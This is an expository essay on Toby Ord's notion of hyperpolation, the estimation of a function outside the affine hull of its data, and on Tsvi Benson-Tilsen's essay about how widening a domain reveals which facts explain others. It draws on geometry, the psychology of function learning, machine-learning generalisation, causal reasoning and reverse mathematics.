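# Generalising to a wider domain: hyperpolation and the work of Tsvi Benson-Tilsen

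## What is hyperpolation, and where does the idea come from?

Hyperpolation is a kind of generalisation. It means estimating the value of a function at a point outside the line, plane or flat space that contains all the points with known values. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed the word in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) as a companion to the two older terms in the title.

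Suppose someone measures soil moisture every ten metres along a straight footpath across a field. Estimating the moisture on the path halfway between two readings is interpolation. Estimating it further along the path, past the last reading, is extrapolation. Estimating it thirty metres to the left of the path is hyperpolation, because that spot lies off the line on which all the readings were taken.

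People use "interpolation" and "extrapolation" loosely as well as technically. Ord gives the examples of a critic who calls a new style of music an interpolation between two genres, and a futurist who extrapolates from affordable travel by land, sea and air to affordable travel in space. He wants "hyperpolation" to be used loosely too, mainly in discussing creativity, but its technical meaning comes first and is quite exact.

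### The definitions

A function assigns a value to each point in a set called its domain. In the field example, the points are places and the value is the moisture at each place. Ord considers an unknown function f: ℝⁿ → ℝ, which takes a point with n coordinates and returns a single real number. The available data is a list of pairs (xᵢ, f(xᵢ)), each giving a location and the value there. The task, which he calls function generalisation, is to use this list to estimate f(x) at a new point x. The closer the estimate is to the true value, the better the method has done.

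Two standard notions from geometry divide the task. Both start from weighted sums of the known points:

x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₖxₖ, where α₁ + α₂ + … + αₖ = 1.

If no weight is negative, the sum is an ordinary weighted average of the known points. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the points. For points along a line, it is the segment between the outermost two. For points scattered on a plane, it is the polygon formed by a rubber band stretched around them.

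Suppose the weights can also be negative but must still sum to 1. A negative weight on a point moves the sum away from it, so the result can lie beyond the known points, though only in directions determined by those points. The set of all these sums is the *affine hull*, the smallest flat space that contains the points. It can be a line, a plane, or a space of three or more dimensions, and it extends infinitely in each of its directions.

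Ord then sorts every case of function generalisation by where the new point lies:

- *Interpolation*: x is in the convex hull of the known points.
- *Extrapolation*: x is outside the convex hull but in the affine hull.
- *Hyperpolation*: x is outside the affine hull.

Every convex combination is also an affine combination, so the convex hull lies inside the affine hull. Estimating f at a new point therefore involves exactly one of interpolation, extrapolation or hyperpolation. Which one depends only on the locations of the points, not on the values of f.

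Suppose we have readings of f at (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), where the first coordinate is the distance along the path and the second is the distance to one side of it. Estimating f at (1.5,0) is interpolation, because (1.5,0) = ½(1,0) + ½(2,0), where the weights are positive and sum to 1. Estimating f at (3,0) is extrapolation. We can write (3,0) as −½(0,0) + 1½(2,0), where the weights also sum to 1, but at least one weight must be negative because an average of 0, 1 and 2 cannot exceed 2. All the known points have 0 as their second coordinate, so no weighted sum of them equals (1,1), and estimating f there is hyperpolation.

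Whether a point calls for extrapolation or hyperpolation depends on whether it lies on the path's line, not on how far it is from the readings. The points (3,0) and (1,1) are each one unit from the nearest reading, but (3,0) calls for extrapolation and (1,1) for hyperpolation. A spot a millimetre off the path calls for hyperpolation and a spot a hundred kilometres away along the path's line calls for extrapolation, although almost anyone would feel safer guessing the moisture at the nearer spot.

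The boundary between hyperpolation and extrapolation is also rather fragile. If the farmer adds a fourth reading at (1,0.01), barely off the path, the known points span the whole plane, since (1,1) equals 100(1,0.01) − 99(1,0). Under Ord's formal definition, what was hyperpolation is now extrapolation, but this hardly helps the farmer. Even if moisture varied linearly, the estimate at (1,1) would be a hundred times the new reading minus ninety-nine times the old one, so any error in the new reading would be multiplied by a hundred. Ord lists as an open question whether it matters in practice that the data have exactly zero thickness in the new direction.

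Readings contain errors, so Ord describes two versions of the task. In the strict version, the estimated function must pass through every known value. In the flexible version, it can miss some values slightly if that makes the function simpler or more plausible. Statisticians usually call this regression or curve fitting. Under the flexible version, it also makes sense to estimate f at a point that already has a reading, using the other readings to correct it, which Ord calls *autopolation*.

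### Where the definition bends

Machine learning researchers usually distinguish only between interpolation and extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) counts a new sample as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the data and as extrapolation otherwise. By this definition, interpolation is very rare. For the random data analysed in the paper, the chance that a new sample falls inside the hull goes to zero as the number of dimensions rises, unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it. In tests on standard data sets, the chance also falls exponentially with the number of dimensions considered. If nearly everything is extrapolation, the label no longer separates easy cases from hard ones, and the paper concludes that the distinction tracks a model's performance less closely than people had assumed.

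Ord's third heading does only a little to split up this large remainder, because n + 1 well-placed points are enough to span an n-dimensional space. A million images of a thousand pixels each will ordinarily span all thousand dimensions, unless some pixel, or some fixed weighted sum of pixels, has the same value in every image. If the images span the space, their affine hull contains every possible image of that size, so no new image counts as hyperpolation.

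Ord sketches a curved version of the definition that suits such data better. It replaces the flat space with a *manifold*, a space that may bend, such as the surface of a sphere. He gives the example of the world's mobile phones, whose positions in three-dimensional space lie close to the two-dimensional surface of the Earth. Many researchers assume that natural data generally cluster near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it (the manifold hypothesis). In the curved version, interpolation and extrapolation stay on the manifold, while hyperpolation leaves it. If the manifold is a sphere, interpolation and extrapolation follow great circles, and hyperpolation moves to spheres of larger or smaller radius.

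The flat and curved definitions can classify the same estimate very differently. Phones all over the globe have a convex hull that fills nearly the whole ball, so on the flat definition someone who estimates the temperature at the centre of the Earth from phone readings is interpolating. On the curved definition they are hyperpolating, which is surely the better description. A drawback of the curved definition is that a polygon drawn on a sphere divides the surface into two finite parts, and neither is obviously its inside. Ord accepts that on some manifolds the difference between interpolation and extrapolation may therefore be one of degree.

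Ord also extends the definition to cases where the data fill their original domain but a new variable then widens it. For example, one could start with values of f(x) for many x and then ask about a function of two variables, f(x, y). The farmer might add time to his map of moisture and ask how wet the soil will be tomorrow. Ord requires the omitted variable to have been constant while the data were collected. If the walker with the probe took two hours to cover the path on a hot afternoon, the far end may look drier only because it had longer to dry, and the farmer would mistake a difference in time for a difference in place.

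A good test case is *analytic continuation*, which extends a function of complex numbers beyond the region where its values are given. (Complex numbers form a plane, and the real numbers are one line in it.) A commenter on a forum posting of Ord's abstract wondered whether this counts as extrapolation, and another replied that it stays within the original space and so adds no dimension. That is right if the starting region is a patch of the plane, because a patch is already two-dimensional. But one can also start with values on the real line alone and extend the function to complex numbers off it. By Ord's definition that is hyperpolation. It is also unusually secure, because the values on the line uniquely determine the values near it if the function is analytic, meaning that around each point a power series gives its values.

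Nothing so strong holds for soil. Infinitely many patterns of moisture agree with the readings along the path and disagree everywhere else. Ord says that hyperpolation is not a well-posed problem with one canonical answer, and that the same is true of interpolation and extrapolation. The definition identifies the kind of problem but doesn't provide a method for solving it.

### The word and its predecessors

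According to Forethought's profile *Toby Ord*, Ord is a Senior Researcher at Oxford University, was previously at the Future of Humanity Institute, and wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. He is not a specialist in machine learning. The prefix in "hyperpolation" means "beyond", as in "hyperspace", and Ord had used it before. His list of publications dates the hyperpolation paper to 2024 and includes two papers from the 2000s on hypercomputation, the study of computation beyond what ordinary computers can do.

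In the body of the 2024 paper, Ord presents hyperpolation as a previously unknown relative of the two familiar concepts. He qualifies this in a footnote, reporting that since writing the essay he has learned of two closely related approaches, one from experimental psychology and the other from the study of creativity.

The psychologists Lucas, Sterling and Kemp posed the same problem twelve years before Ord. In *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning* (2012), they describe a learner who sees examples from an n-dimensional space and must make predictions throughout an (n + 1)-dimensional space that encloses it. To study what people assume before seeing any data, they chose a task in which the data barely constrain the predictions. Their participants could extend several simple functions off a line of examples. Ord treats superspace extrapolation as identical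 to hyperpolation, which is very nearly right. His definition allows any number of extra dimensions rather than exactly one, and he treats the task as separate from extrapolation rather than a kind of it. Ord's own contributions are the word "hyperpolation" and the scheme that gives interpolation, extrapolation and hyperpolation each their own region of space.

His other predecessor is the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, though the connection to her work is looser. Her *Creativity in a Nutshell* distinguishes three ways of being creative. The first is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a physicist does when comparing an atom to the solar system. The second is to explore a *conceptual space*, a structured style of thought such as a school of painting or a branch of chemistry. The third is to transform the space, which makes possible thoughts that the old style ruled out.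 She compares exploring to turning off the motorway onto a small road already on the map, and the most drastic kind of transformation to re-routing the motorway itself.

Ord links hyperpolation to transformation, which Boden says may involve "altering, adding, or deleting dimensions of the original conceptual space". Only adding dimensions matches hyperpolation, which never deletes them. In Ord's main definition, the wider space also exists beforehand and the data are confined to a slice of it, whereas Boden's creator changes what the space contains. Her account is closer to his secondary case, in which a function of one variable becomes a function of two. Ord says only that the two ideas appear to be closely connected, and notes that Boden's is not spelled out formally.

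Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had approached a similar idea from a different direction. He studied mathematics and logic and joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in June 2017, according to Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*. There he worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. He now works on enhancing human intelligence through the Berkeley Genomics Project, and writes essays about minds and why alignment is hard, such as *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*.

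Posting as tsvibt (2022), Benson-Tilsen described an idea related to Ord's in *Expanding the domain of discourse reveals structure already there but hidden*, more than two years before Ord's paper and without using the word "hyperpolation". The domain of discourse is the range of cases over which someone is considering a claim, and the essay is about what one can learn by enlarging it. Benson-Tilsen wants to know which facts explain which others when they always occur together within the narrower range, rather than to estimate an unknown function. His name isn't in Ord's acknowledgements or bibliography, and the two seem to have reached their ideas independently.

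## How can known cases tell us anything about a new dimension?

Measurements along a line don't rule out any value off it. Suppose a surface F(x, y) agrees with every reading on the line y = 1. Then F(x, y) + (y − 1)h(x, y) also agrees with them for any function h, because the added term is zero on the line. By choosing h, we can give the surface any height at a given point off the line. Hyperpolation therefore requires a reason besides fit to prefer some surfaces to others. Ord argues that simplicity can be that reason, because a complicated curve is sometimes a slice through a simpler surface.

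### The ripple and the cone

In Ord's main example, scientists have measured a wavy curve so finely that they have no doubt about its shape. Far from the centre it looks like cos(x), but near the centre its waves are wider. By trial and error the scientists find its equation:

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)).

The easiest way to continue the curve in a second direction, y, is *extrusion*, which assumes that nothing changes in the new direction, so that f(x, y) = f(x). Ord also mentions adding a copy of the curve in the new direction, which gives f(x) + f(y). As it stands, this sum does not fit the data. If the readings lie on the line y = 0, for instance, it is too high at every reading by f(0) = cos 20 ≈ 0.41.

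His preferred answer starts from the number 400, which has no obvious reason to be there. Replacing it with y² gives cos(√(x² + y²)). Since √(x² + y²) is the distance r from the point (0, 0), this is cos(r), a circular ripple like the one a pebble makes in a pond. The original curve is the slice along y = −20, and 400 is the square of the slice's distance from the centre. One of the two colleagues who tried the puzzle guessed a rotationally symmetric pattern of ridges and realised that the slice must be off-centre, but gave a formula without the square root.

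The same trick works on the hyperbola f(x) = √(x² + 1). Replacing the 1 with y² gives √(x² + y²) = r, whose graph is a cone. A lamp often casts a patch of light with a hyperbolic edge on a nearby wall. Someone who recognises the patch as a slice through a cone of light can predict whether a book held up in the middle of the room would be lit, then check by holding one there.

Ord sees similar reasoning in cosmology. The constants of physics permit life. This looks like a coincidence if there is only one universe, but less so if there are universes with every combination of values, since we could only have arisen in one that permits life. We can't observe other universes to check this, but Ord values the hypothesis for what it explains about ours.

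The scientists can work out the form of the equation by combining readings from different values of x. This helps them extrapolate in the y direction, even though they have only one reading at each value of x.

A smaller case, made up for illustration, shows how much depends on the choice of surface. The readings all lie on the line y = 1 and follow cos(√(x² + 1)) exactly. Here are four surfaces that fit them:

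| Surface | Value at (0, 1), on the line | Value at (0, 0) | Value at (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrusion: cos(√(x² + 1)) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ripple centred on (0, 0): cos(√(x² + y²)) | 0.54 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Ripple centred on (0, 2): cos(√(x² + (y − 2)²)) | 0.54 | −0.42 | 1 |
| Replacing 1 with y: cos(√(x² + y)) | 0.54 | 1 | 0.16 |

The ripple centred on (0, 0) predicts a value of 1 there, while extrusion predicts cos 1 ≈ 0.54. One reading at that point would distinguish them, but more readings along y = 1 would not, however accurate.

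The two ripples are mirror images, and Ord accepts that the data may leave both equally likely. But he says that if we know the coordinates of the line, we have strong reason to choose the ripple centred on (0, 0), because its equation is shorter. This seems too hasty, because which equation is shorter depends on where we measure y from. If we measured it from the line itself, the centres would be at (0, −1) and (0, 1), and neither equation would be shorter. Ord's other way of breaking a symmetry is more convincing. When we imagine how the scene in a photograph will continue, we picture leaves falling from a tree rather than leaping up onto it, because we know which way time runs.

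### Fewer constants or fewer variables?

Ord conjectures that the ripple is the best extension of his curve, apart from its mirror image, but says that a definite answer would need a full theory of mathematical simplicity. Without one, it isn't obvious that the ripple is better than extrusion, because the ripple's equation has fewer constants but more variables.

There is a serious case for choosing between hypotheses by counting their variables. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The photographs are consistent with the hypothesis that the labels swap when that pixel is yellow. They propose preferring hypotheses that depend on as few features as possible, which here means ignoring the pixel. Ignoring a feature that never varied in the data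 is extrusion, so this standard favours extrusion over the ripple.

Aaronson and colleagues also prove that, given enough examples, any hypothesis that uses few features and fits the data will very probably keep working on new data, provided that every feature that matters to the hypothesis or to the truth is distributed as before. If the truth is a ripple and y changes, this requirement isn't met. The theorem gives conditions under which extrusion is safe, but we can't tell from the slice whether they hold.

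The number of variables a function uses also depends on which variables we start with. If we describe each point by its distance r from the ripple's centre and its angle θ, the ripple is cos(r) and uses one variable, while the extrusion in the table becomes cos(√(r²cos²θ + 1)) and uses both. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this kind of problem famous with the word "grue", which in Aaronson and colleagues' version means green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. All our evidence that emeralds are green is equally evidence that they are grue. We find "grue" needlessly complicated, but people who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would find "green" complicated, since they would have to define it with a date.

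Aaronson and colleagues deal with part of the problem by counting directions in space instead of coordinates, so that rotating the axes makes no difference. But switching to distance and angle isn't a rotation, and by their count the ripple still needs two directions. Probably no formal measure can settle the matter without some view about which quantities are natural.

Ord describes the choice in Bayesian terms. We start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible function, then update it on the data and use the resulting probabilities to estimate the new value. All four surfaces in the table fit the readings perfectly, so the data don't change their relative probabilities. If someone considered only the first ripple and extrusion, and initially thought the ripple nine times as likely, their average estimate at (0, 0) would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.54 ≈ 0.95, however much data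 they collected from the line. Ord suspects that a best answer other than extrusion may exist only when the whole surface is simpler than the slice.

### What people assume

People have preferences of this kind, and psychologists can measure them. Lucas and colleagues showed 33 participants pairs of horizontal bars and asked them to set the length of a third. One of five hidden rules determined the correct length from the lengths x and y of the first two, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The rules were x alone, the average of x and y, their product, the difference |x − y|, and the larger of the two.

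For each rule, each participant trained on 40 pairs that all lay on one slanted line through the square of possible pairs. They saw the right answer after any guess that was off by more than 0.04. They then made predictions without feedback, including on a six-by-six grid covering the whole square. Because y changes in step with x along a slanted line, some function of x alone would have fitted all 40 examples perfectly under any of the rules.

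Four of the five rules depended on y, and most participants didn't ignore it when predicting from those rules. For every rule, the true function fitted most participants' predictions better than the alternatives the experimenters tested. The average error on the new points ranged from 0.039 for x alone to 0.123 for the difference. Some participants could also describe what they had learned, for example as "the larger of the two values". Seeing two bars on the screen may have encouraged participants to look for a rule that used both.

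The experimenters also rotated each pattern, including its training line, by a quarter turn about the centre of the square. This turned max(x, y), for instance, into max(x, 1 − y). The surface kept its shape, but participants found it much harder to predict. The average error rose from 0.046 to 0.130 for the maximum, from 0.071 to 0.151 for the average, and from 0.123 to 0.247 for the difference. Only the rule "x alone" stayed easy. It became 1 − y, which people could read off as the empty part of a bar. So participants weren't judging simplicity by the shape of the surface. They seem to have had a stock of familiar rules, much as Goodman's imaginary speakers had a stock of familiar words.

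Lucas and colleagues reproduced most of these results with a Bayesian model. Before normalisation, its prior gave weights of 0.5 to linear functions that tend to rise with x and y, 0.4 to linear functions that tend to fall, 0.09 to quadratics and 0.01 to smooth functions of no particular form. The difference, maximum and product rules each got 0.001. The model's predictions were close to people's averages in most cases, even for the rotated rules. Its main failure was on the rotated difference, where a multiple of |x − y| happens to fit the training points perfectly. The model used this multiple and made more extreme predictions than people did.

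The experimenters added the last three families to an existing model specifically to cover the three non-linear rules in the experiment. The match therefore shows that a prior of this sort can produce people's guesses, but not that it would predict their guesses about a sixth rule. The groups were also small. Some versions of the rules had as few as 11 people, and ten of the 32 participants in the final analysis ran out of time before finishing.

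### Is there a general method?

When the abstract of Ord's paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called cousin_it objected that his examples are special. We can interpolate between any set of readings, but the ripple and the cone work only because a simpler surface lies behind the slice. cousin_it asked whether there is a non-trivial way to hyperpolate in general. Another commenter, Zarncke, replied that extrusion is general but boring, and that it is equally boring to interpolate by holding each reading constant until the next one. In both cases, putting constraints on the function gives more interesting methods.

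The "smooth functions" in Lucas and colleagues' model provide such a method. They are drawn from a *Gaussian process*, a prior under which the values at two points are more strongly correlated the closer the points are. In this model the correlation is exp(−d²/θ²), where d is the distance between the points and θ sets how quickly the correlation fades. For readings on a straight line, the best estimate at a distance s from the line is the estimate at the nearest point on the line multiplied by exp(−s²/θ²). With θ = 1, the estimate at (0, 0) in the illustration is 0.54 × 0.37 ≈ 0.20. The method works for any readings, but it extrudes the curve and fades it towards zero, the average value under the prior, so it would never reproduce the ripple.

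So general methods exist, but a version of cousin_it's worry remains. Suppose we know that f never changes by more than one unit per unit of distance. Then the closer together our readings are, the smaller the possible error in our estimates between them. But even if we knew f everywhere on the line y = 1 in the illustration, this assumption would only tell us that f(0, 0) is between −0.46 and 1.54, a range that includes the values from all four surfaces in the table. This objection also applies to extrapolation, since extra readings in the middle of a footpath do little to narrow the possibilities a mile past its end.

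Analytic continuation from a line, which the commenter niplav raised in the same thread, is an exception only if the values on the line are exact. Trefethen (2019) proves in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* that if the known values contain any error, however small, they put no limit on the values elsewhere unless we assume something more about the function.

The natural extra assumption is that the function stays within known bounds, but this may not help much. In one of Trefethen's examples, we know the function on a segment two units long and want its value some distance away at right angles to the segment, which is hyperpolation in Ord's sense. The function is analytic and bounded in the half-strip that extends from the segment in that direction. To get three correct digits at a distance of 2π, about three times the length of the segment, we need roughly 45,000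 correct digits on the segment.

### Noisy data in many dimensions

Real data sets raise a different problem. The definition requires the known cases to lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the full space, and real data rarely do. A large set of thousand-pixel images usually spans all thousand dimensions, which leaves no room for hyperpolation. With fewer images than pixels, nearly every new image counts as hyperpolation. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) implies the same for any data set with fewer points than dimensions. Adding a few images can therefore change whether a new image counts as hyperpolation, even though it hardly changes the task.

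Noise makes this worse. Suppose the images really vary in only ten directions, but the camera adds a slight random error to every pixel. Each image then lies slightly off the ten-dimensional flat space, in its own random direction, and 1,001 of them will span the whole space of possible images.

This thin spread in the other 990 directions is almost useless for prediction. The cubic 4t³ − 3t stays between −1 and 1 while t is between −1 and 1, but at t = 100 it equals 3,999,700. If the data extend 0.01 units either side of a line and we want an estimate one unit away, an error of this shape that was too small to notice in the data would grow by a factor of about four million. For a polynomial of degree n, *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) gives an upper limit on such growth of roughly n(ω + √(ω² − 1))ⁿ, where ω is the distance we want to reach divided by the half-width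 of the data. The paper also identifies classes of very smooth functions for which estimates well outside the range of the data become steadily more accurate as the data increase. But its data are spread evenly across a box with a fixed width in every direction, and ω would be enormous in any direction where the box had almost no width.

It makes sense, then, to ignore directions in which the data barely vary. *Principal component analysis* finds the directions in which a data set varies most, and we can keep just enough of them to account for, say, 95% of the variation. The data lie near the flat space defined by these directions, and hyperpolation means moving well away from it. But the boundary depends on the chosen percentage. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* reports that, for patches of images, the number of directions needed varied with the cut-off, which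 ranged from 90% to 99%, and with the kind of image.

The same paper gives figures for how rarely new points fall inside the convex hull. For points scattered evenly in a ball of d dimensions, the number needed to make interpolation likely is about 2^(d/2)/d, which is roughly 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. The researchers also took features that a trained network had extracted from photographs. With ten features, 90% of the test photographs fell inside the hull of about a million training photographs. The share dropped to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. It doesn't help if the data lie on a curve, because a curve that winds through many dimensions has a hull with just as many.

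Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that this measures the hull in the wrong space. He imagines two neurons that respond most strongly to different positions along a track. As an animal moves between two known positions, the pair of responses traces a curve. The two known points span only a straight line, and most of the curve between them lies off it, so the flat definition counts those points as hyperpolation even though they are ordinary interpolation when measured along the track.

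He then looked for such hidden tracks in image classifiers. He used an autoencoder, a network that compresses data to a few numbers and reconstructs the original from them. The layer he studied had 128 artificial neurons, but four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

Compression can also create this result artificially. No corner of a cube lies inside the hull of the other corners, but when the 2021 researchers flattened many-dimensional cubes into two dimensions with eight standard techniques, the pictures misleadingly suggested interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that his compression preserves the information the classifier needs, but doesn't guarantee that it preserves the hull. He doesn't put much weight on the hull himself. A test image's closeness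 to the training images was a better guide to whether the network would classify it correctly.

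## What does Benson-Tilsen say a wider domain reveals?

In Ord's ripple example, the scientists know one slice of a surface and have to guess the rest. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, is interested in situations where we may already know all the relevant facts but can't tell which of them explain the others. He suggests looking at a wider range of cases. Facts that always occur together in the narrow range may occur separately in the wider one, and the way they separate is evidence of how they were related all along.

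He has in mind complex systems such as minds and ecosystems, where many features reinforce each other. Suppose a parasite evolves chemical defences against the immune system of one host species. It now does better in that host than in others, so it evolves to swim to the layer of water where the host lives. There it meets the host more often, which puts more pressure on it to improve its defences. The swimming and the defences each seem to be a cause of the other. Waves grow in a similar way, because wind pushes a wave higher and a higher wave catches more wind.

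Benson-Tilsen describes the essay as closer to research notes than to exposition. It consists mostly of examples, and he works out the one about circles in the most detail.

### Four ways to define a circle

Each of these conditions picks out the circles among smooth closed curves in the plane:

- *Equidistance*: some point is equally far from every point on the curve.
- *Constant curvature*: the curve bends equally sharply everywhere.
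- *Maximal area*: no curve of the same length encloses more area.
- *Symmetry*: we can slide the curve continuously along itself by a movement of the whole plane.

We can prove that each of the four conditions implies the other three. Since there are proofs in both directions, they don't show whether a circle has constant curvature because it encloses the most area, or the other way round.

Benson-Tilsen asks why a wheel rolls. We might say that it rolls because its rim is symmetric, that the rim is symmetric because it has constant curvature, and that it has constant curvature because its points are equidistant from the axle. He asks whether we would be as satisfied with an equally logical explanation that ended with the rim enclosing the most area for its length. He adds that the original question is ambiguous. Someone might want to know why the axle stays level rather than why the motion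 is continuous, and equidistance seems a much more direct answer to that.

His original symmetry condition contained a mistake. It required the curve's *isometries*, the movements of the plane that preserve all distances and map the curve to itself, to form a connected group, meaning that we can pass gradually from any of these movements to any other. A reader pointed out that a circle's isometries include reflections as well as rotations, and there is no gradual route from one to the other, so the condition excluded every circle. Benson-Tilsen agreed and proposed requiring only that the isometries include a connected group, which the rotations provide. He added that the curve might also have to be "nowhere constant", presumably to exclude a "curve" that stays at a single point. The correction doesn't affect the rest of his argument.

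### What happens on other surfaces

On surfaces other than the plane, a curve can satisfy one of the conditions without satisfying another. We measure distance and bending within the surface, as an ant walking on it would. The distance between two points is the length of the shortest path along the surface. To see how a curve bends as it crosses the edge of a cube, we can unfold the two faces and lay them flat.

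Benson-Tilsen starts with a curve of constant curvature drawn near the corner of a cube. Three right angles meet at the corner, so there are only 270 degrees around it. If the curve goes around the corner but isn't centred on it, it crosses its own track and misses its starting point after one lap. If it stays near that corner, it closes up only after four laps. Constant curvature is the only one of the conditions that this curve meets.

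The equator of a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, is symmetric because we can spin the torus. But no point on the surface is equally far from all of the equator, and the equator doesn't enclose an area, since cutting along it leaves the torus in one piece. A curve can also enclose maximal area without being equally far from a central point. If two tall, thin towers stand close together, a circle on the ground that just surrounds both bases encloses the whole surface of both towers, a large area for its length. But an ant walking from the middle of the circle to the far side of a tower has to go around the tower, so some points on the circle are farther from the middle than others.

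On a cone, a circle around the tip meets all four conditions. A small circle on the side is equidistant from its own centre but isn't symmetric, because spinning the cone moves it. Benson-Tilsen seems to count it as a curve of maximal area too, but this is true only compared with nearby curves. On a cone rolled from half a disc of paper, a circle of the same length around the tip encloses twice as much area.

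He also says that all four conditions coincide again on a sphere, though this needs a small qualification. A closed curve on a sphere has a region on each side, so "area" has to mean the area of the smaller one. Even then, a curve longer than the equator can wind back and forth across the equator and divide the sphere exactly in half, so that it encloses the largest possible area without being a circle.

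An endless cylinder of radius 1 gives an example that is easy to check. Its waist is the circle around it at height 0. Spinning the cylinder slides the waist along itself, so the waist is symmetric. If we slit the cylinder and unroll it, the waist becomes a straight line, so within the surface it has a constant curvature of zero. By Pythagoras, the distance from a point at height h to the point on the waist at angle θ is √(h² + θ²), where θ runs from −π to π. From height 1, the distance varies between 1 and about 3.30, and from height 10 between 10 and about 10.48. The variation shrinks with height but never disappears, so the waist isn't equidistant from any point on the cylinder.

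An egg is an example of the remaining case. The points one centimetre from a spot on its side form an equidistant loop, but the loop bends slightly less on the side nearer the pointed end, where the shell is more curved.

| Curve | Equidistant | Constant curvature | Maximal area | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle in the plane | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Off-centre curve around a cube's corner | No | Yes | No | No |
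| Equator of a torus | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Circle around two towers | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small circle on a cone's side | Yes | Yes | Only locally | No |
| Waist of a cylinder | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loop on an egg | Yes | No | No | No |

These examples rule out ten of the twelve implications. Symmetry still implies constant curvature, and maximal area implies it with some exceptions. Widening the range of cases can only remove implications, because anything true of all curves on all surfaces is also true of curves in the plane.

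Symmetry still implies constant curvature. Sliding the curve along itself carries any point on it to any other without changing its shape, so the curve must bend equally everywhere. This argument works on any surface. The argument that maximal area implies constant curvature is less secure. If one stretch of a curve bent more sharply than another, we could pull it in slightly and push the flatter stretch out by the same area. The curve would then be shorter, and we could use the spare length to enclose more area. But if the curve already cuts a sphere in half, spare length does not help it enclose more.

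Symmetry implies equidistance only if some point stays still while the curve slides. The distance from that point to the curve must then be the same all the way round. In the plane, every rotation has a centre, so we hardly notice that we are assuming this. But when we spin a cylinder about its axis, every point on its surface moves. Benson-Tilsen thinks symmetry does imply equidistance on any surface with the topology of a plane or sphere. He suspects relationships like these were implicit in the proofs for the plane, but doesn't know how to make that clear. Checking which facts about the plane each proof uses would seem to help a lot.

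But an implication that holds everywhere may not be an explanation. A footprint always implies a step, but it doesn't explain the step. The step explains the footprint, even though many steps leave none. So we can't identify explanations from the table alone. Symmetry is a plausible explanation of constant curvature because of the argument about sliding, not just because the implication holds on every surface.

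### Throwing water on the sidewalk

When we study causes, we can do more than look for exceptions. Benson-Tilsen considers two theories about a sidewalk. In one, rain makes the sidewalk wet and the wetness makes people slip. In the other, slipping makes the sidewalk wet and the wetness makes it rain. The second theory is absurd, but records of rain, wetness and slipping may fit both equally well.

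Suppose it rains on half of all days. The sidewalk is wet on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, and someone slips on 40% of days when the sidewalk is wet and 10% of days when it isn't. Overall, someone slips on 25% of days. We can also calculate in reverse, starting from the frequency of slipping, and get the same frequency for every combination of rain, wet sidewalk and slipping.

Now suppose someone throws water on the sidewalk every day. If rain causes wetness and wetness causes slipping, it will still rain on 50% of days, but someone will slip on 40% of days. If slipping causes wetness and wetness causes rain, someone will still slip on 25% of days, but it will rain on 80% of days. The experiment can also test a third theory that fits the original records, in which wetness causes both rain and slipping. In that case, both will become more common.

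Unlike the move from the plane to other surfaces, this experiment shows what causes what. For the parasite, Benson-Tilsen suggests comparisons rather than an experiment. We could look at species that live nearby, fill a similar niche or share recent ancestors, or we could look back in time. We could ask why this worm evolved this way when others in its group didn't. For the waves, he asks whether any would form if a perfectly uniform wind blew over perfectly flat water. Wave height and wind may reinforce each other now, but something else may have started the process.

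### Dropping axioms

Mathematicians have a formal way of doing something similar. In *reverse mathematics*, they start from deliberately weak axioms and find out which further axioms a theorem requires. Benson-Tilsen uses three theorems as his example:

- Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that every consistent set of axioms in first-order logic describes at least one possible structure.
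- The Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed curve in the plane that doesn't cross itself has an inside and an outside.
- The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which says that every bounded sequence of real numbers contains a subsequence that converges.

Ordinary set theory proves all three, so within it each trivially implies the others. It makes little sense to ask there which is stronger.

The usual weak starting point is a system called RCA₀, which guarantees, roughly, only the sets of whole numbers that a computer program could work out. It can't prove any of the three theorems. To prove the completeness theorem (for countable languages) or the Jordan curve theorem, we have to add *weak König's lemma*, which is the principle that every infinite tree that forks at most two ways at each point contains an endless path. RCA₀ with this lemma is called WKL₀. Conversely, if we add either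 theorem to RCA₀, we can prove the lemma, so the two theorems are equivalent.

The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem needs a stronger axiom. Over RCA₀ it is equivalent to *arithmetical comprehension*, which guarantees a set for every property of whole numbers that we can define using "for every whole number" and "there is a whole number". The resulting system, ACA₀, proves weak König's lemma, but WKL₀ doesn't prove arithmetical comprehension. So there are structures in which the completeness and Jordan curve theorems hold but the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem fails.

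Dropping an axiom widens the domain because more structures satisfy the axioms that remain. Like the plane, ordinary set theory guarantees so much that real differences between the theorems don't show. But the equivalence is relative to RCA₀, and a still weaker set of axioms could in principle separate the two equivalent theorems.

### Why is 3 × 4 = 12?

Benson-Tilsen can't resolve the simplest example in the essay. The facts 3 × 4 = 12 and 12/4 = 3 follow from each other. He feels that the multiplication comes first, but says he doesn't know how and asks readers to tell him.

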